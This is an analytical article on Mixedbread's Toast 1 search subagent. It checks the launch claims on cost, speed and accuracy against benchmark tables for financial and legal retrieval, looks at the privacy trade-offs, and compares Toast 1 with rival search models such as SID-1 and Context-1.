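If Sol gained the same percentage from fusion as Toast 1 did on each test, its scores would rise to about 0.92 on BrowseComp-Plus, 0.62 on OfficeQA Pro and 0.64 on LongSeal. It would lead RRF ×3 by 0.06 on BrowseComp-Plus, where the two are now almost level. Sol might gain less, since a model that already finds most of the evidence has less left to find in extra runs. But the near-tie on BrowseComp-Plus is clearly due in large part to fusion, because Toast 1's score in its default setting is 0.059 below Sol's.

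Toast 1's default setting is therefore the right one to compare with a single run of Opus 5 or Sol when judging which model searches better. A buyer with a fixed budget also has good reason to consider RRF ×3, because three merged runs of Toast 1 cost less than one high-effort run of Opus 5 or Sol on all three tests, and they finish sooner.

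## How much cheaper and faster is it?

Averaged over Mixedbread's three search tests, a default run of Toast 1 costs about a tenth as much as a high-effort run of GPT-5.6 Sol and takes about a thirteenth of the time. Compared with Claude Opus 5, it costs about a sixteenth as much and takes about a fifth of the time. No other model in the comparison matches Toast 1's search quality on any test in less time, but GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek each match it on one test for less money.

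### What Mixedbread charges

Mixedbread launched Toast 1 at a 40% discount, which still applied on 1 December 2026, according to its *Pricing* page. The table gives launch-day prices per million tokens, along with Toast 1's regular price.

| | Input | Cached input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toast 1, launch price | $0.30 | $0.036 | $0.72 |
| Toast 1, regular price | $0.50 | $0.06 | $1.20 |
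| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |

Toast 1's input tokens cost a seventeenth as much as those of Opus 5 or Sol. Luna's input tokens cost even less, but only because OpenAI had cut its price two weeks earlier. Luna previously cost $1 for input and $6 for output, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum.

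Mixedbread bills the searches separately. Toast 1's semantic searches cost $1 per thousand, and its greps cost $0.10 per thousand. Customers who query Mixedbread Search without Toast 1 pay $4 per thousand semantic searches. The $1 rate hasn't changed. CostBench's *All Mixedbread Plans & Pricing* lists the same rate alongside indexing prices that Mixedbread has since cut.

### The price of one search

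The cost of the 102,536 input tokens and 1,248 output tokens in the sample run on retail and healthcare jobs depends heavily on caching.

With caching, the provider stores the results of processing the conversation so far and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. Mixedbread charges 88% less for these cached tokens and stores them for free. OpenAI's discount is about as large, but it charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the text, according to an announcement that Willison quotes.

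The two extremes for the sample run are:

No caching: 102,536 × $0.30/million + 1,248 × $0.72/million = $0.032

Full caching: 102,536 × $0.036/million + 1,248 × $0.72/million = $0.005

The true cost lies between them, because the model has to process each passage once at full price before it can reuse it. If the model read 50,000 tokens in the last of the three turns, about 50,000 tokens were new and the other 52,500 were repeats, and the run would have cost about 1.8 cents. Pruning reduces the benefit of caching, since a provider can normally reuse only the text before the first change.

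The searches add to this cost. The run included seven ordinary semantic searches, an overview search and two greps. If Mixedbread bills the overview search as a semantic one, the searches cost 0.8 cents together and bring the total to about 2.6 cents. Agentic Search allows at most 17 searches per query, so the search charge can't exceed 1.7 cents.

### Cost and waiting time in the three tests

The next table gives the cost per query and the median waiting time from Mixedbread's launch comparison, with Opus 5 and Sol at high effort.

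| | BrowseComp-Plus | OfficeQA Pro | LongSeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toast 1, default | $0.044, 8 s | $0.035, 8 s | $0.024, 7 s |
| Toast 1, RRF ×3 | $0.099, 10 s | $0.079, 10 s | $0.071, 7 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.574, 39 s | $0.535, 42 s | $0.535, 28 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.434, 159 s | $0.422, 120 s | $0.155, 12 s |

A company that runs 10,000 searches a month like those in BrowseComp-Plus would pay about $440 a month with default Toast 1, $4,300 with Sol and $5,700 with Opus 5.

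Sol is slow on the two harder tests even with its reasoning effort set to none, taking 67 seconds on BrowseComp-Plus. That time probably comes from the number of turns and how long a large model needs to read and write at each one. Toast 1 needs fewer turns because it searches in parallel, and its small model spends less time on each.

Opus 5 has a Fast Mode that runs 2.5 times as fast for double the price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. On BrowseComp-Plus, Fast Mode would cut the wait to 16 seconds at best, which is still twice as long as Toast 1 takes, and raise the cost to about $1.15.

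Medians don't measure how long the slowest searches take, and Mixedbread doesn't publish figures for those. Waiting times also depend on how busy each company's servers were during the tests.

### Where "10 times" and "12 times" come from

Mixedbread doesn't say which comparisons produced its two headline figures. The table below divides each rival's cost and time by those of the Toast 1 setting beside it.

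| Test | Toast 1 setting | Rival | Cost | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Default | Opus 5, high | 13× | 4.9× |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Default | Sol, low | 8.3× | 10× |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Default | Sol, high | 9.8× | 20× |
| BrowseComp-Plus | RRF ×3 | Sol, high | 4.4× | 16× |
| OfficeQA Pro | Default | Opus 5, high | 15× | 5.3× |
| OfficeQA Pro | RRF ×3 | Sol, high | 5.3× | 12× |
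| LongSeal | Default | Opus 5, off | 20× | 3.4× |
| LongSeal | Default | Sol, low | 4.9× | 1.6× |

The 12-times figure may come from OfficeQA Pro, where Sol at high effort took exactly 12 times as long as RRF ×3. But Sol scored higher than RRF ×3 even at low effort, when it took 65 seconds, or 6.5 times as long.

The headline figure of 10 is close to the cost ratio between Sol at high effort and default Toast 1 on BrowseComp-Plus, though Sol is clearly the better searcher in that comparison. The figure understates the gap with Opus 5, which costs 13 to 15 times as much as default Toast 1 on the two tests where they score about the same.

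A buyer shouldn't expect one switch to bring both the largest saving and the largest speedup. Replacing Opus 5 with Toast 1 mainly saves money, while replacing Sol with RRF ×3, the Toast 1 setting that comes closest to Sol's quality on BrowseComp-Plus, mainly saves time. Among comparisons at equal quality, default Toast 1 against low-effort Sol on BrowseComp-Plus comes nearest to both headline figures, with Sol costing 8.3 times as much and taking 10 times as long.

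LongSeal is the exception on speed, because Sol at low effort takes only 1.6 times as long as Toast 1. With reasoning off, Sol is as fast as Toast 1 but finds the right document less often. Sol took 12 seconds or less at every effort level, so Mixedbread's statement that frontier models took "between 20 seconds and four minutes" doesn't hold for this test. Toast 1's 20-fold saving over Opus 5 on LongSeal also comes with a clear loss of quality.

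Prime Intellect's chart of averages shows a smaller saving, with Toast 1's higher setting only about 3.5 times cheaper than the next frontier system. Prime Intellect also repeats the claim of "12x faster", but its own chart shows about 85 seconds for that system and 8 to 10 for Toast 1, which makes Toast 1 roughly 8.5 to 11 times faster.

### Cheap models that come close

Luna and DeepSeek are the main challenge to the claim about price. The next table sets their best results beside default Toast 1.

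| Test | Model | nDCG@10 | Cost per query | Median wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OfficeQA Pro | Toast 1, default | 0.491 | $0.035 | 8 s |
| OfficeQA Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 0.498 | $0.019 | 144 s |
| LongSeal | Toast 1, default | 0.682 | $0.024 | 7 s |
| LongSeal | DeepSeek, max | 0.680 | $0.0075 | 118 s |

Luna matches Toast 1 on OfficeQA Pro at about half the cost, and DeepSeek matches it on LongSeal at about a third of the cost, but both take 18 times as long. Both are also cheaper than Toast 1 on BrowseComp-Plus, at 1.7 cents for Luna and 2.3 cents for DeepSeek, but they score much lower.

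Before its July price cut, Luna would have cost about 9.4 cents per query on OfficeQA Pro, more than 2.5 times as much as Toast 1. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) attributes such cuts partly to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models.

We can test the price and speed claims separately by asking, for each test, which other model matches default Toast 1's score most cheaply and which matches it most quickly. (DeepSeek counts as a match on LongSeal, since it falls short by only 0.002.)

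| Test | Cheapest match | Its cost relative to Toast 1 | Fastest match | Its wait relative to Toast 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Sol, medium | 7.8× | Sol, low | 10× |
| OfficeQA Pro | Luna, high | 0.5× | Opus 5, high | 5.3× |
| LongSeal | DeepSeek, max | 0.3× | Opus 5, low | 2.1× |

Toast 1 is the fastest in every row, by a factor of 2 to 10, but it is the cheapest only on BrowseComp-Plus. Its speed matters most when a person is waiting for the answer or a larger model can't continue without it. For a batch of look-ups that can run overnight, a company might get equally good results for less money from Luna or DeepSeek, provided the searches resemble the ones those models are good at.

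### Does the cost include the searches?

Mixedbread's notes on its tests say only that it calculated the cost "at list prices with prompt caching". They don't mention the search charge.

The rivals' costs can't include searches at the ordinary rate of $4 per thousand semantic searches. A single search at that rate costs $0.004, more than the $0.0033 total for Luna's cheapest run on LongSeal. Mixedbread may have counted only token costs for every model, or it may have priced all their searches at the lower Toast 1 rate.

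This matters little for Opus 5 and Sol, whose tokens cost far more than the searches. It could reverse the result for the cheap models. Suppose that the published costs cover only tokens, that the customer uses Mixedbread Search, and that both agents make eight semantic searches per query on OfficeQA Pro:

Luna: $0.0188 + 8 × $0.004 = $0.051

Toast 1: $0.0354 + 8 × $0.001 = $0.043

Toast 1 becomes cheaper than Luna at six or more searches, and the same is true against DeepSeek on LongSeal. The search discount therefore helps Toast 1 compete on price with cheap models on Mixedbread's engine. A company with its own search engine doesn't pay Mixedbread for searches with either model, so Luna would keep its price advantage there.

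### The missing cost and what may have caused it

One row of the launch tables has no cost at all, the row for GPT-5.6 Terra on BrowseComp-Plus with reasoning off. Mixedbread explains that it left out costs that came out negative because the logs recorded more cached tokens than input tokens. The usual formula shows how this can happen:

cost = (input − cached) × input price + cached × cached price + output × output price

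If the logs wrongly recorded 100,000 input tokens and 120,000 cached tokens, the first term would be −20,000 tokens at Terra's price of $2 per million, or −4 cents. The cached tokens would add only 2.4 cents.

A smaller error of this kind would make a cost too low but not negative, so it would be easy to miss in the table. Terra's next row looks suspicious because it lists 4.9 cents at low effort, compared with 12.1 at medium, while the same two settings differ by only a cent on OfficeQA Pro. Such errors would make rivals look cheaper than they are and so understate Toast 1's advantage, unless Toast 1's own rows have the same fault.

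### Two sets of costs in one post

The text of the launch post gives lower costs for Toast 1 than its tables do:

| | Text | Tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | $0.016–0.023 | $0.024–0.044 |
| RRF ×3 | $0.05–0.07 | $0.071–0.099 |

Every cost in the tables is higher than the range given in the text. Mixedbread doesn't explain the difference, and neither of the two obvious explanations fits all the figures.

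The tables might include the search charge while the text leaves it out. Eight searches would raise the text's low figure of 1.6 cents to the 2.4 cents listed for LongSeal. But it would take 21 searches to raise the high figure of 2.3 cents to the 4.4 cents listed for BrowseComp-Plus. Agentic Search doesn't allow that many, though Mixedbread may have tested with a higher limit. The tables might instead use the regular price, which is two thirds higher than the launch price. At that price, the text's range for the default setting would be 2.7 to 3.8 cents, which doesn't match the tables' range of 2.4 to 4.4 cents.

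The tables are the safer source because they give a cost for each test, and Mixedbread says it calculated every model's cost in them the same way. They also fit the post's statement that Toast 1 is 7 to 11 times cheaper than systems of similar quality. Using the tables' figures for default Toast 1, Sol costs 7.8 to 12 times as much on BrowseComp-Plus and OfficeQA Pro, depending on the test and Sol's effort level. With the text's figures, the ratio would be at least 15.

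### Prices since August

Toast 1's prices haven't changed since the launch, but its discount could end. Its token costs would then rise by two thirds, and Opus 5 would cost about 8 times as much as Toast 1 on BrowseComp-Plus, instead of 13 times.

Mixedbread has cut its search engine's price for high-quality indexing from $3 to $0.50 per million tokens, and for storage from $0.50 to $0.10 per million tokens a month. It counts a page as 2,000 tokens, so a collection the size of OfficeQA Pro's, at 89,000 pages, would now cost $89 to index, down from $534, and about $18 a month to store. The costs per query don't include these charges.

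Rivals' price cuts are larger than Toast 1's discount. OpenAI's promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol ended on 30 November, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, but a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs $2 for input and $10 for output. If it used as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol did at high effort on BrowseComp-Plus, a query would cost at most 17 cents, about 4 times as much as with default Toast 1 and less than twice as much as with RRF ×3.

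Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, has narrowed the cost gap less. Anthropic estimates that it costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, partly because it uses fewer tokens. With the same saving on BrowseComp-Plus, it would cost about 34 cents per query, nearly 8 times as much as default Toast 1.

Among low-priced models, Toast 1 is no longer the cheaper option for any kind of token. In September, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. If it used as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Luna did on OfficeQA Pro, it would cost less than a cent per query, about a quarter of Toast 1's cost. Mixedbread's comparison dates from August and includes none of these newer models, so their search quality and waiting times in the same loop are unknown.

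## Does it help a larger model do financial and legal work?

With Toast 1 as its subagent, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 70% of the questions in a hard financial test, up from 33% on its own. In a legal test, its score stayed the same, but it used 71% fewer tokens. In both tests, Sol gained Mixedbread's search engine along with Toast 1, so neither improvement can be attributed to Toast 1 alone.

### Two centuries of government accounts

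The financial test is OfficeQA Pro V2, which has new documents and questions. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes the collection as about 1,400 PDFs of US Treasury accounts, with roughly 120,000 pages covering 1793 to 2024. The test's 90 questions need evidence from 6.7 documents on average and as many as 24, compared with about two for questions in the original OfficeQA Pro.

AI agents wrote the questions, other agents solved them from scratch, and people reviewed the ones that passed. Databricks removed any question that a model could answer from memory or the web alone, so a system has to find evidence in the collection to do well.

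One question of medium difficulty asks for the average yearly increase in Medicare spending from 1990 to 1994, found by fitting a straight line to the five annual figures. The agent has to collect the figures from five separate reports, and it must use the latest revised figure for each year instead of the first one published. If y₁ to y₅ are the five figures, the slope of the line is:

yearly increase = (−2y₁ − y₂ + y₄ + 2y₅) / 10

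An agent that takes a 1990 figure $100 million too low will get an answer $20 million too high. Databricks accepts only exact matches, so this answer earns nothing, even if the other four figures and the arithmetic are right. (An error in the 1992 figure would do no harm, because that year has no weight in the slope.)

### From 33% to 70%

The next table gives the main results. Mixedbread ran the two systems that use Toast 1, and the other results come from Databricks. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and Genie is Databricks' agent for answering questions about company data.

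| System | Correct answers | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sol at high effort, in Codex with Toast 1 | 70% | $1.18 |
| Stanford's team in a live competition | 63.3% | Not given |
| Sol at low effort, in Codex with Toast 1 | 61% | $0.75 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Genie | 60% | $4.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Genie | 58.6% | $8.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra in Genie | 53.4% | $1.67 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | About 45% | $37.36 |
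| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 33.3% | $4.70 |

Adding Toast 1 and Mixedbread's engine to Codex more than doubled Sol's score and cut its cost by three quarters. Databricks doesn't give the reasoning effort for its own Codex run, so a different setting could explain part of the difference, but not a large part, because Sol reached 61% with Toast 1 even at low effort.

Mixedbread calls Fable 5 in Genie "the previous best performer", which leaves out Stanford's higher score.

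### What caused the gain?

At least three things changed between Sol's 33% and its 70%. Sol could delegate its searches to Toast 1, Toast 1 could search with Mixedbread's engine, and Mixedbread had parsed the PDFs into text in advance.

Parsing matters a lot in this collection. The oldest accounts use the long s, which looks like an f, and abbreviate "ditto" to "do." in their tables. One of the easier questions is what the Treasury paid John Jay as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793, and an agent that doesn't understand "do." may not recognise which payments were his. Later accounts have foldout tables and dense columns. Databricks found that Fable 5, running in Claude Code, repeatedly tried to parse documents, which is why each question cost $37.

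Genie avoids this by working from text that Databricks has already parsed. Across five models, Genie raised the average score from 26% to 50%. Databricks' *Evaluating AI Agents Live at the Grounded Reasoning Cup* says that parsing "contributes significantly" to this gain but doesn't say how much. Sol gained about 25 points in Genie without Toast 1, which is more than two thirds of the 37 points it gained with Toast 1. A good system can therefore produce most of the improvement without Toast 1.

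The competition results also depended heavily on the system around the model. Databricks found an average gap of 30.4 points between the best and worst teams using the same model.

### The missing run

Two more runs of Sol in Codex would separate the three causes. Sol would work from parsed text with its ordinary file tools in the first run, and use Mixedbread Search directly, without Toast 1, in the second. Mixedbread has published neither, and its OfficeQA Pro V2 results list no setup between Sol alone and Sol with Toast 1. Databricks has released the parsed documents and its scoring code, so other researchers could do the first run without help from either company.

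The closest substitute is Mixedbread's earlier experiment on the original OfficeQA Pro. Mixedbread Search alone raised Codex's score by eight points, to within a point of its oracle score. Mixedbread gave the baseline agent both extracted text and page images, so the gain came mostly from better search rather than parsing. Toast 1 would have had almost no room to improve accuracy on that test.

Mistral also reports that its search tools improved accuracy on the original OfficeQA Pro while reducing turns and tokens. Better search tools alone can therefore provide some of the benefits that Mixedbread attributes to Toast 1.

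But Toast 1 may contribute more on V2, whose questions draw on about three times as many documents, so one good search is less likely to find everything. The Medicare question suits an agent that can search for five annual reports in parallel and return only the relevant pages. Sol with Toast 1 also scored 11 points higher than Sol in Genie at a seventh of the cost, even though Genie also had parsed text. However, the two setups used different search engines and harnesses, so some of the gap may not be due to Toast 1.

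Parsing and search together probably account for much of the gain in accuracy, with Toast 1 adding an unknown amount.

### Is 70% really better than 60%?

On 90 questions, 70% is 63 correct answers and 60% is 54. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 90 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 90) = 0.071

Sol with Toast 1 leads Fable 5 in Genie by 10 points, which could be chance because the 95% margin of error is about 14 points. Its 37-point lead over Sol alone is more than five standard errors, too large to be chance.

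A question-by-question comparison would be more precise, because both systems answered the same questions. Only questions that one system got right and the other got wrong would count, and Sol with Toast 1 must have got nine more of these right than the other system did. A split of 15 to 6 would just pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance, but 18 to 9 would not. Mixedbread hasn't published the answers to individual questions, so nobody else can check the split.

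Errors in the official answers could also affect the scores. The document-analysis company Parsewise examined the original OfficeQA Pro, and Bozhinov's *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA* reports that 15 of the 133 official answers seemed out of date because later bulletins had revised the figures. Databricks had not yet confirmed this. Accepting all 15 would raise Parsewise's score from 58.7% to 69.9%, a bigger change than the gap between Sol with Toast 1 and Fable 5 in Genie. V2 uses different questions but also relies on revised figures. Parsewise has since claimed the top result on V2 for its own agent, but the post making that claim gives no score.

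### The comparison with the competition winners

Stanford's team got its 57 correct answers under much harder conditions than Toast 1 did. The Grounded Reasoning Cup took place in San Francisco on 17 June 2026, according to CIIR, a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst whose team came second. The 11 teams received the documents 36 hours beforehand and had 15 minutes for each round of 15 questions. Mixedbread tested Toast 1 about two months later and had no such deadline.

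Each team could have people help with its answers and could resubmit up to three answers. Databricks therefore warns against comparing the live scores directly with ordinary test runs.

Stanford used Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Before the event, the team traced its agent's mistakes on the original OfficeQA and turned them into more than 100 written procedures for tasks such as finding the right table or interpreting common financial terms. This way of improving a general model worked about as well on this test as Toast 1 did with Sol at low effort.

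### The saving is firmer than the lead

Sol with Toast 1 is clearly the cheaper system, even if it isn't clearly the more accurate one. At low effort it matched Fable 5 in Genie for less than a fifth of the cost. At high effort it cost 28% as much. (Prime Intellect puts the high-effort saving at 3.7 times, apparently using the rounded $1.15 in the text of Mixedbread's post instead of the $1.18 in its table.)

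Mixedbread gives these costs "at list prices" but doesn't specify whether they include Toast 1's own charges. Adding those charges would make little difference to the comparison. A Toast 1 search cost about 3.5 cents on the original OfficeQA Pro, so even 20 searches per question would add about 70 cents, and the total would still be less than half of what Fable 5 cost in Genie.

Preparing the documents is a larger expense. Databricks excludes the one-time cost of parsing from Genie's figures, and Mixedbread doesn't mention the cost of indexing in its figures. Indexing the whole collection at high quality would have cost $720 in August, or $8 for each of the 90 questions. Since Mixedbread's price cut, it costs $120. A company that asks thousands of questions about one collection would hardly notice the indexing cost, but for a single investigation it could be the main cost.

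### A synthetic law firm

A lawyer drafting a sale agreement may search the firm's past files to see what it accepted in similar deals, or what a particular client has insisted on before. Real files are confidential, so Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, created a fictional firm called Calderwood & Harkness. *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes the firm's 9,288 files, which come from 266 matters (a matter is one case or project for a client) and contain 108 million tokens of text. Agents have to complete 250 tasks using these files.

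Each matter began as a short specification with facts such as a 10% escrow (part of the price that a third party holds after a sale) or a two-year non-compete clause. A program then turned the specification into 10 to 200 realistic documents. Harvey can work out the right answers from the specification, but the agent sees only the documents.

Many tasks have no obvious search keyword, and the evidence may be spread across many matters. A language model grades each result against a list of specific criteria. When Harvey tested Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, each took at least five minutes per task and met only about half the criteria.

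### Fewer tokens, same score

Mixedbread tested Sol on 33 of the 250 tasks, chosen at random. Unlike the financial test, this one includes a run with Mixedbread Search but without Toast 1. The tokens per turn in the table are total tokens divided by total turns across all 33 tasks.

| How Sol searched | Total tokens | Turns per task | Tokens per turn | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own file search | 80.6M | 21.7 | 113,000 | 55 |
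| Mixedbread Search | 47.0M | 14.6 | 98,000 | 55 |
| Toast 1 on Mixedbread Search | 23.0M | 11.2 | 62,000 | 55 |

Mixedbread Search alone accounts for 58% of the saving, and Toast 1 for the other 42%. The search engine seems to have saved tokens mostly by cutting the number of turns by a third, presumably because Sol found useful passages sooner. Toast 1 seems to have saved them mostly by cutting the number of tokens in each turn by 36%, as a subagent should, since the passages it rejects stay out of the main model's context.

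This explanation assumes the totals count only Sol's tokens. Mixedbread describes them as "totals across the 33 tasks" and doesn't say whether they include Toast 1's tokens.

If the totals don't include Toast 1's own tokens, the true saving is smaller. Toast 1's sample run on retail and healthcare jobs used about 104,000 tokens. At that rate, seven Toast 1 searches per task would use about 24 million tokens over the 33 tasks, which would cancel the reduction from 47.0 million to 23.0 million.

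Using Toast 1 would still save money. At launch prices, those 24 million tokens would cost at most about $7 on Toast 1, plus a few dollars for the searches. The 24 million tokens that Sol no longer processed would have cost at least $12, even if all of them had qualified for OpenAI's discount on cached text.

Mixedbread reports that total cost fell by "over 60%", less than the 71% fall in tokens. The total may include Toast 1's charges, or most of the tokens Sol saved may have been cached ones, which are cheaper.

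### Why didn't better search raise the score?

Harvey's findings suggest that better search should have helped. Pereyra and Grupen report that the models mostly reasoned correctly about what they found but often failed to find everything relevant. The models did worst on tasks that required a long list of matters or files. The share of tasks on which a model met every criterion fell to zero as the number of required points grew.

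The score stayed flat, but with only 33 tasks, Toast 1 could have helped or hurt by several points without the test detecting it. Mixedbread doesn't give a margin of error. If task scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points and we treat the runs as independent, the 95% margin on the difference between two 33-task averages would be around 14 points.

Pereyra and Grupen offer another explanation, that the agents failed "to know when to keep looking", probably because they never formed a clear picture of what the files contained. They don't blame poor search strategy, since the agents usually found the core information. A faster way to find that information doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that has found 12 of 20 relevant deals still needs a reason to suspect that there are more.

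Stopping early was already the main weakness of agents on these tasks, and Toast 1 could make it worse. Sol has to judge whether a search it didn't carry out was thorough enough, and a short, well-ranked list can look complete when it isn't. Toast 1 also has its own limit on rounds. Sol took about half as many turns with Toast 1 as on its own, which saved money but could also mean that it stopped too early.

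Sol could instead use the saved tokens to search more. For example, it could keep querying Toast 1 for further examples until two searches in a row found nothing new. Mixedbread didn't test whether Sol would score higher with Toast 1 if it used as many tokens as it does alone. For a law firm, that test would be more useful than comparing costs at the same score, because missing a relevant precedent can cost much more than a few dollars' worth of tokens.

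Harvey suggests letting agents build indexes, summaries or memories of the files in advance and reuse them. Mixedbread's index partly does this, but it stores passages rather than a list of the firm's deals and their terms. A firm could add some of this information by labelling each agreement with its type and main terms. Toast 1 could then use filter_chunks to list every agreement with a given label, without guessing how each one was worded.

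Indexing the fictional firm would have cost about $324 in August and would cost $54 now. Sol used about 1.7 million fewer tokens per task with Toast 1, which saved between 87 cents and $8.70 depending on how many of those tokens were cached. Excluding Toast 1's own charges, these savings would cover the current cost of indexing after about 6 to 62 tasks.

### What the main model no longer sees

A model that does its own searching also finds information it wasn't looking for. While collecting Medicare figures, Sol might find two reports with different numbers for 1990 and work out that the Treasury had revised them. If Toast 1 does the searching and returns only one of the reports, Sol has no sign that another figure exists and may fit a line correctly to the wrong numbers.

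The same can happen with contracts. Suppose Sol uses Toast 1 to find the clause on early termination, and Toast 1 returns the clause from the original agreement but not an amendment that replaced it. Sol could then quote the clause accurately in a memo that gives the client bad advice.

How much Sol can check depends on what Toast 1 returns. A ranked list lets Sol read the evidence itself but doesn't show what is missing. An empty or short list could mean that the collection lacks the evidence or that Toast 1 searched badly.

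Mixedbread records every query, tool call and round of an agentic search in a trace. A person can inspect the trace to find out why the agent missed something, and a developer could pass parts of it to the main model. But the ordinary search response contains only a list of passages, and sending Sol the full trace would use some of the tokens that delegation is meant to save.

With hosted tools, Toast 1 writes the answer itself. The response includes the queries it sent, but the developer has to request the passages they returned. Mixedbread marks a run as completed normally even if Toast 1 answered because it ran out of searches, so that answer looks much like one it wrote because it had enough evidence. The developer can check the number of calls, since a run that used all 16 probably hit the limit.

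Some of these risks are easy to reduce. A developer can follow Mixedbread's advice to have Toast 1 report when the evidence is insufficient, and request an answer along with the ranked passages so that the main model receives that warning. Letting Sol keep a simple search tool would also help, because it could then look for a later amendment or open the page before a quoted clause. For important work, Sol could send Toast 1 a second request for documents that revise or contradict the first results. Each check adds some cost, but Toast 1's price is low enough to make them affordable.

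### Which documents still leave the company?

Prime Intellect promotes Toast 1 partly on privacy. According to its case study, a frontier model that searches a company's files "leaks all this proprietary and sensitive information to the model provider". Delegating the search to Toast 1 reduces what the provider receives. In the sample run, Toast 1's semantic searches put 35 passages into its context, and it returned seven. If Sol had been the main model, OpenAI would have received those seven along with the question.

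But the seven passages are the most relevant ones, and in a legal or financial case they may also be the most sensitive. Sol can't reason about a contract clause unless OpenAI's servers process it.

The provider's data retention rules therefore still matter. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic was keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that OpenAI was testing a system to look for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and responses.

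Delegation also means giving files to a second company. A model with ordinary file tools sends its provider only the files it opens, while Mixedbread has to process every file its customer wants to search and stores them by default. Mixedbread's *Security & Compliance* states that all processing and managed storage take place in the United States. This could be an obstacle for a European law firm, though Mixedbread offers the standard contract terms for transferring personal data from the EU, the UK and Switzerland.

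Large customers can instead keep the files and the index in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption key. The content still passes through Mixedbread's servers, but according to *Bring Your Own Bucket*, Mixedbread processes it in memory and retains only usage records.

A company that connects Toast 1 to its own search engine doesn't have to give Mixedbread its whole collection. Mixedbread receives only the passages that Toast 1 reads, but its Chat Completions service stores each exchange unless the developer turns storage off. However, the company would lose Mixedbread's search engine, which produced much of the token saving in the legal test. Mixedbread hasn't published tests of Toast 1 as a subagent with any other search engine.

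## Which other search agents does it compete with?

Toast 1 competes with several other models trained to search, none of which appears in Mixedbread's launch comparison. Three of them, Context-1, Harness-1 and T-Search, have open weights. Their makers mostly use different measures from Mixedbread's, so readers can't tell from the published scores which agent searches best.

*The new agentic search models* (2026), a search practitioner's overview, explains why companies train specialised search models. Large general models learned to search on the web, where search engines work nearly flawlessly. A company's own search engine is usually simpler, so developers have to compensate with long instructions and checks, which use extra tokens. The overview names SID-1 as the first specialised model.

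### SID-1 learned to search in parallel

SID-1 comes from SID, a search research lab. According to *Your RAG stack has about a year left*, in the newsletter Machine Learning at Scale, SID made it by training Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning. SID-1 returns a ranked list of documents.

*Training SID-1 to beat GPT-5 at search with 1k+ QPS RL* (Rumpf and Dauncey, 2026) describes how SID trained SID-1. At each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 256 questions. It gets a higher reward for finding the right documents, ranking them well and finishing quickly. An attempt can take about 20 searches, so one step can require 81,920 searches (256 × 16 × 20).

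The reward for speed led SID-1 to make more tool calls in each turn. During training, it went from about five calls per attempt to about 20, while the number of turns stayed at three or four. Making 20 searches one at a time would take 18 to 30 seconds, but SID-1 takes 5.5 seconds on average. Toast 1 also saves time by making several searches at once.

SID let the model choose its own search methods. It learned to use vector search more often than keyword search, and it sometimes sends narrow and broad keyword queries together. Late in a search, it may write a passage that could answer the question, then look for real passages with a similar meaning. Mixedbread discourages its agent from guessing at a document's wording, but SID-1's behavior suggests that guessing can work well when the guess is a full passage and the engine matches by meaning.

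Machine Learning at Scale reports a recall of 0.84 for SID-1 on a test covering finance, science, law, email and general knowledge, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.1 and 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in SID's own chart, plain SID-1 is about level with GPT-5.1, and only a version labelled "4x" is clearly above it. The 0.84 is therefore probably the score for the 4x version, which presumably combines four runs.

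SID offers access to its model through a waitlist, and the hosting company Baseten also lists it (*SID 1*). By May 2026, SID was training a successor, SID-2.

### Context-1 and its small context

Chroma (2026) made Context-1 from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. The company first fine-tuned it on searches by larger models such as Kimi K2.5, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Context-1 returns a ranked list of documents. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

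The main part of Chroma's reward combines recall, R, with precision, P, the share of returned documents that are relevant:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A higher β gives recall more weight. Chroma began with β² = 16 and lowered it to 4 during training. Suppose a question has four relevant documents. One run returns all four and 16 irrelevant ones, and another returns only two of the relevant ones. At the start of training, the long list scores 0.81 and the short one 0.52. By the end, both score 0.56. The agent therefore learns to search widely before learning to be selective.

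Context-1 works in a context of about 32,000 tokens, a quarter of Toast 1's, so it has to prune often. Training raised its pruning accuracy from 82% to 94%.

On BrowseComp-Plus, Context-1 scored 0.87 with one run and 0.96 when four runs were merged. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.84. These figures appear to be the share of questions for which the returned documents included the answer.

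Chroma also tested how much its small context held back larger models. When it gave GPT-5.2 a budget of 200,000 tokens and removed the pruning tool, the model's score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 0.82 to 0.94. Chroma attributes this to models tending to stop early when they are constantly asked to prune or finish. Sonnet 4.5's score on the same test fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86. Mixedbread's loop has a much larger context, but the GPT-5.2 result supports the concern that a search loop designed for a small agent can make a frontier model look worse than it is.

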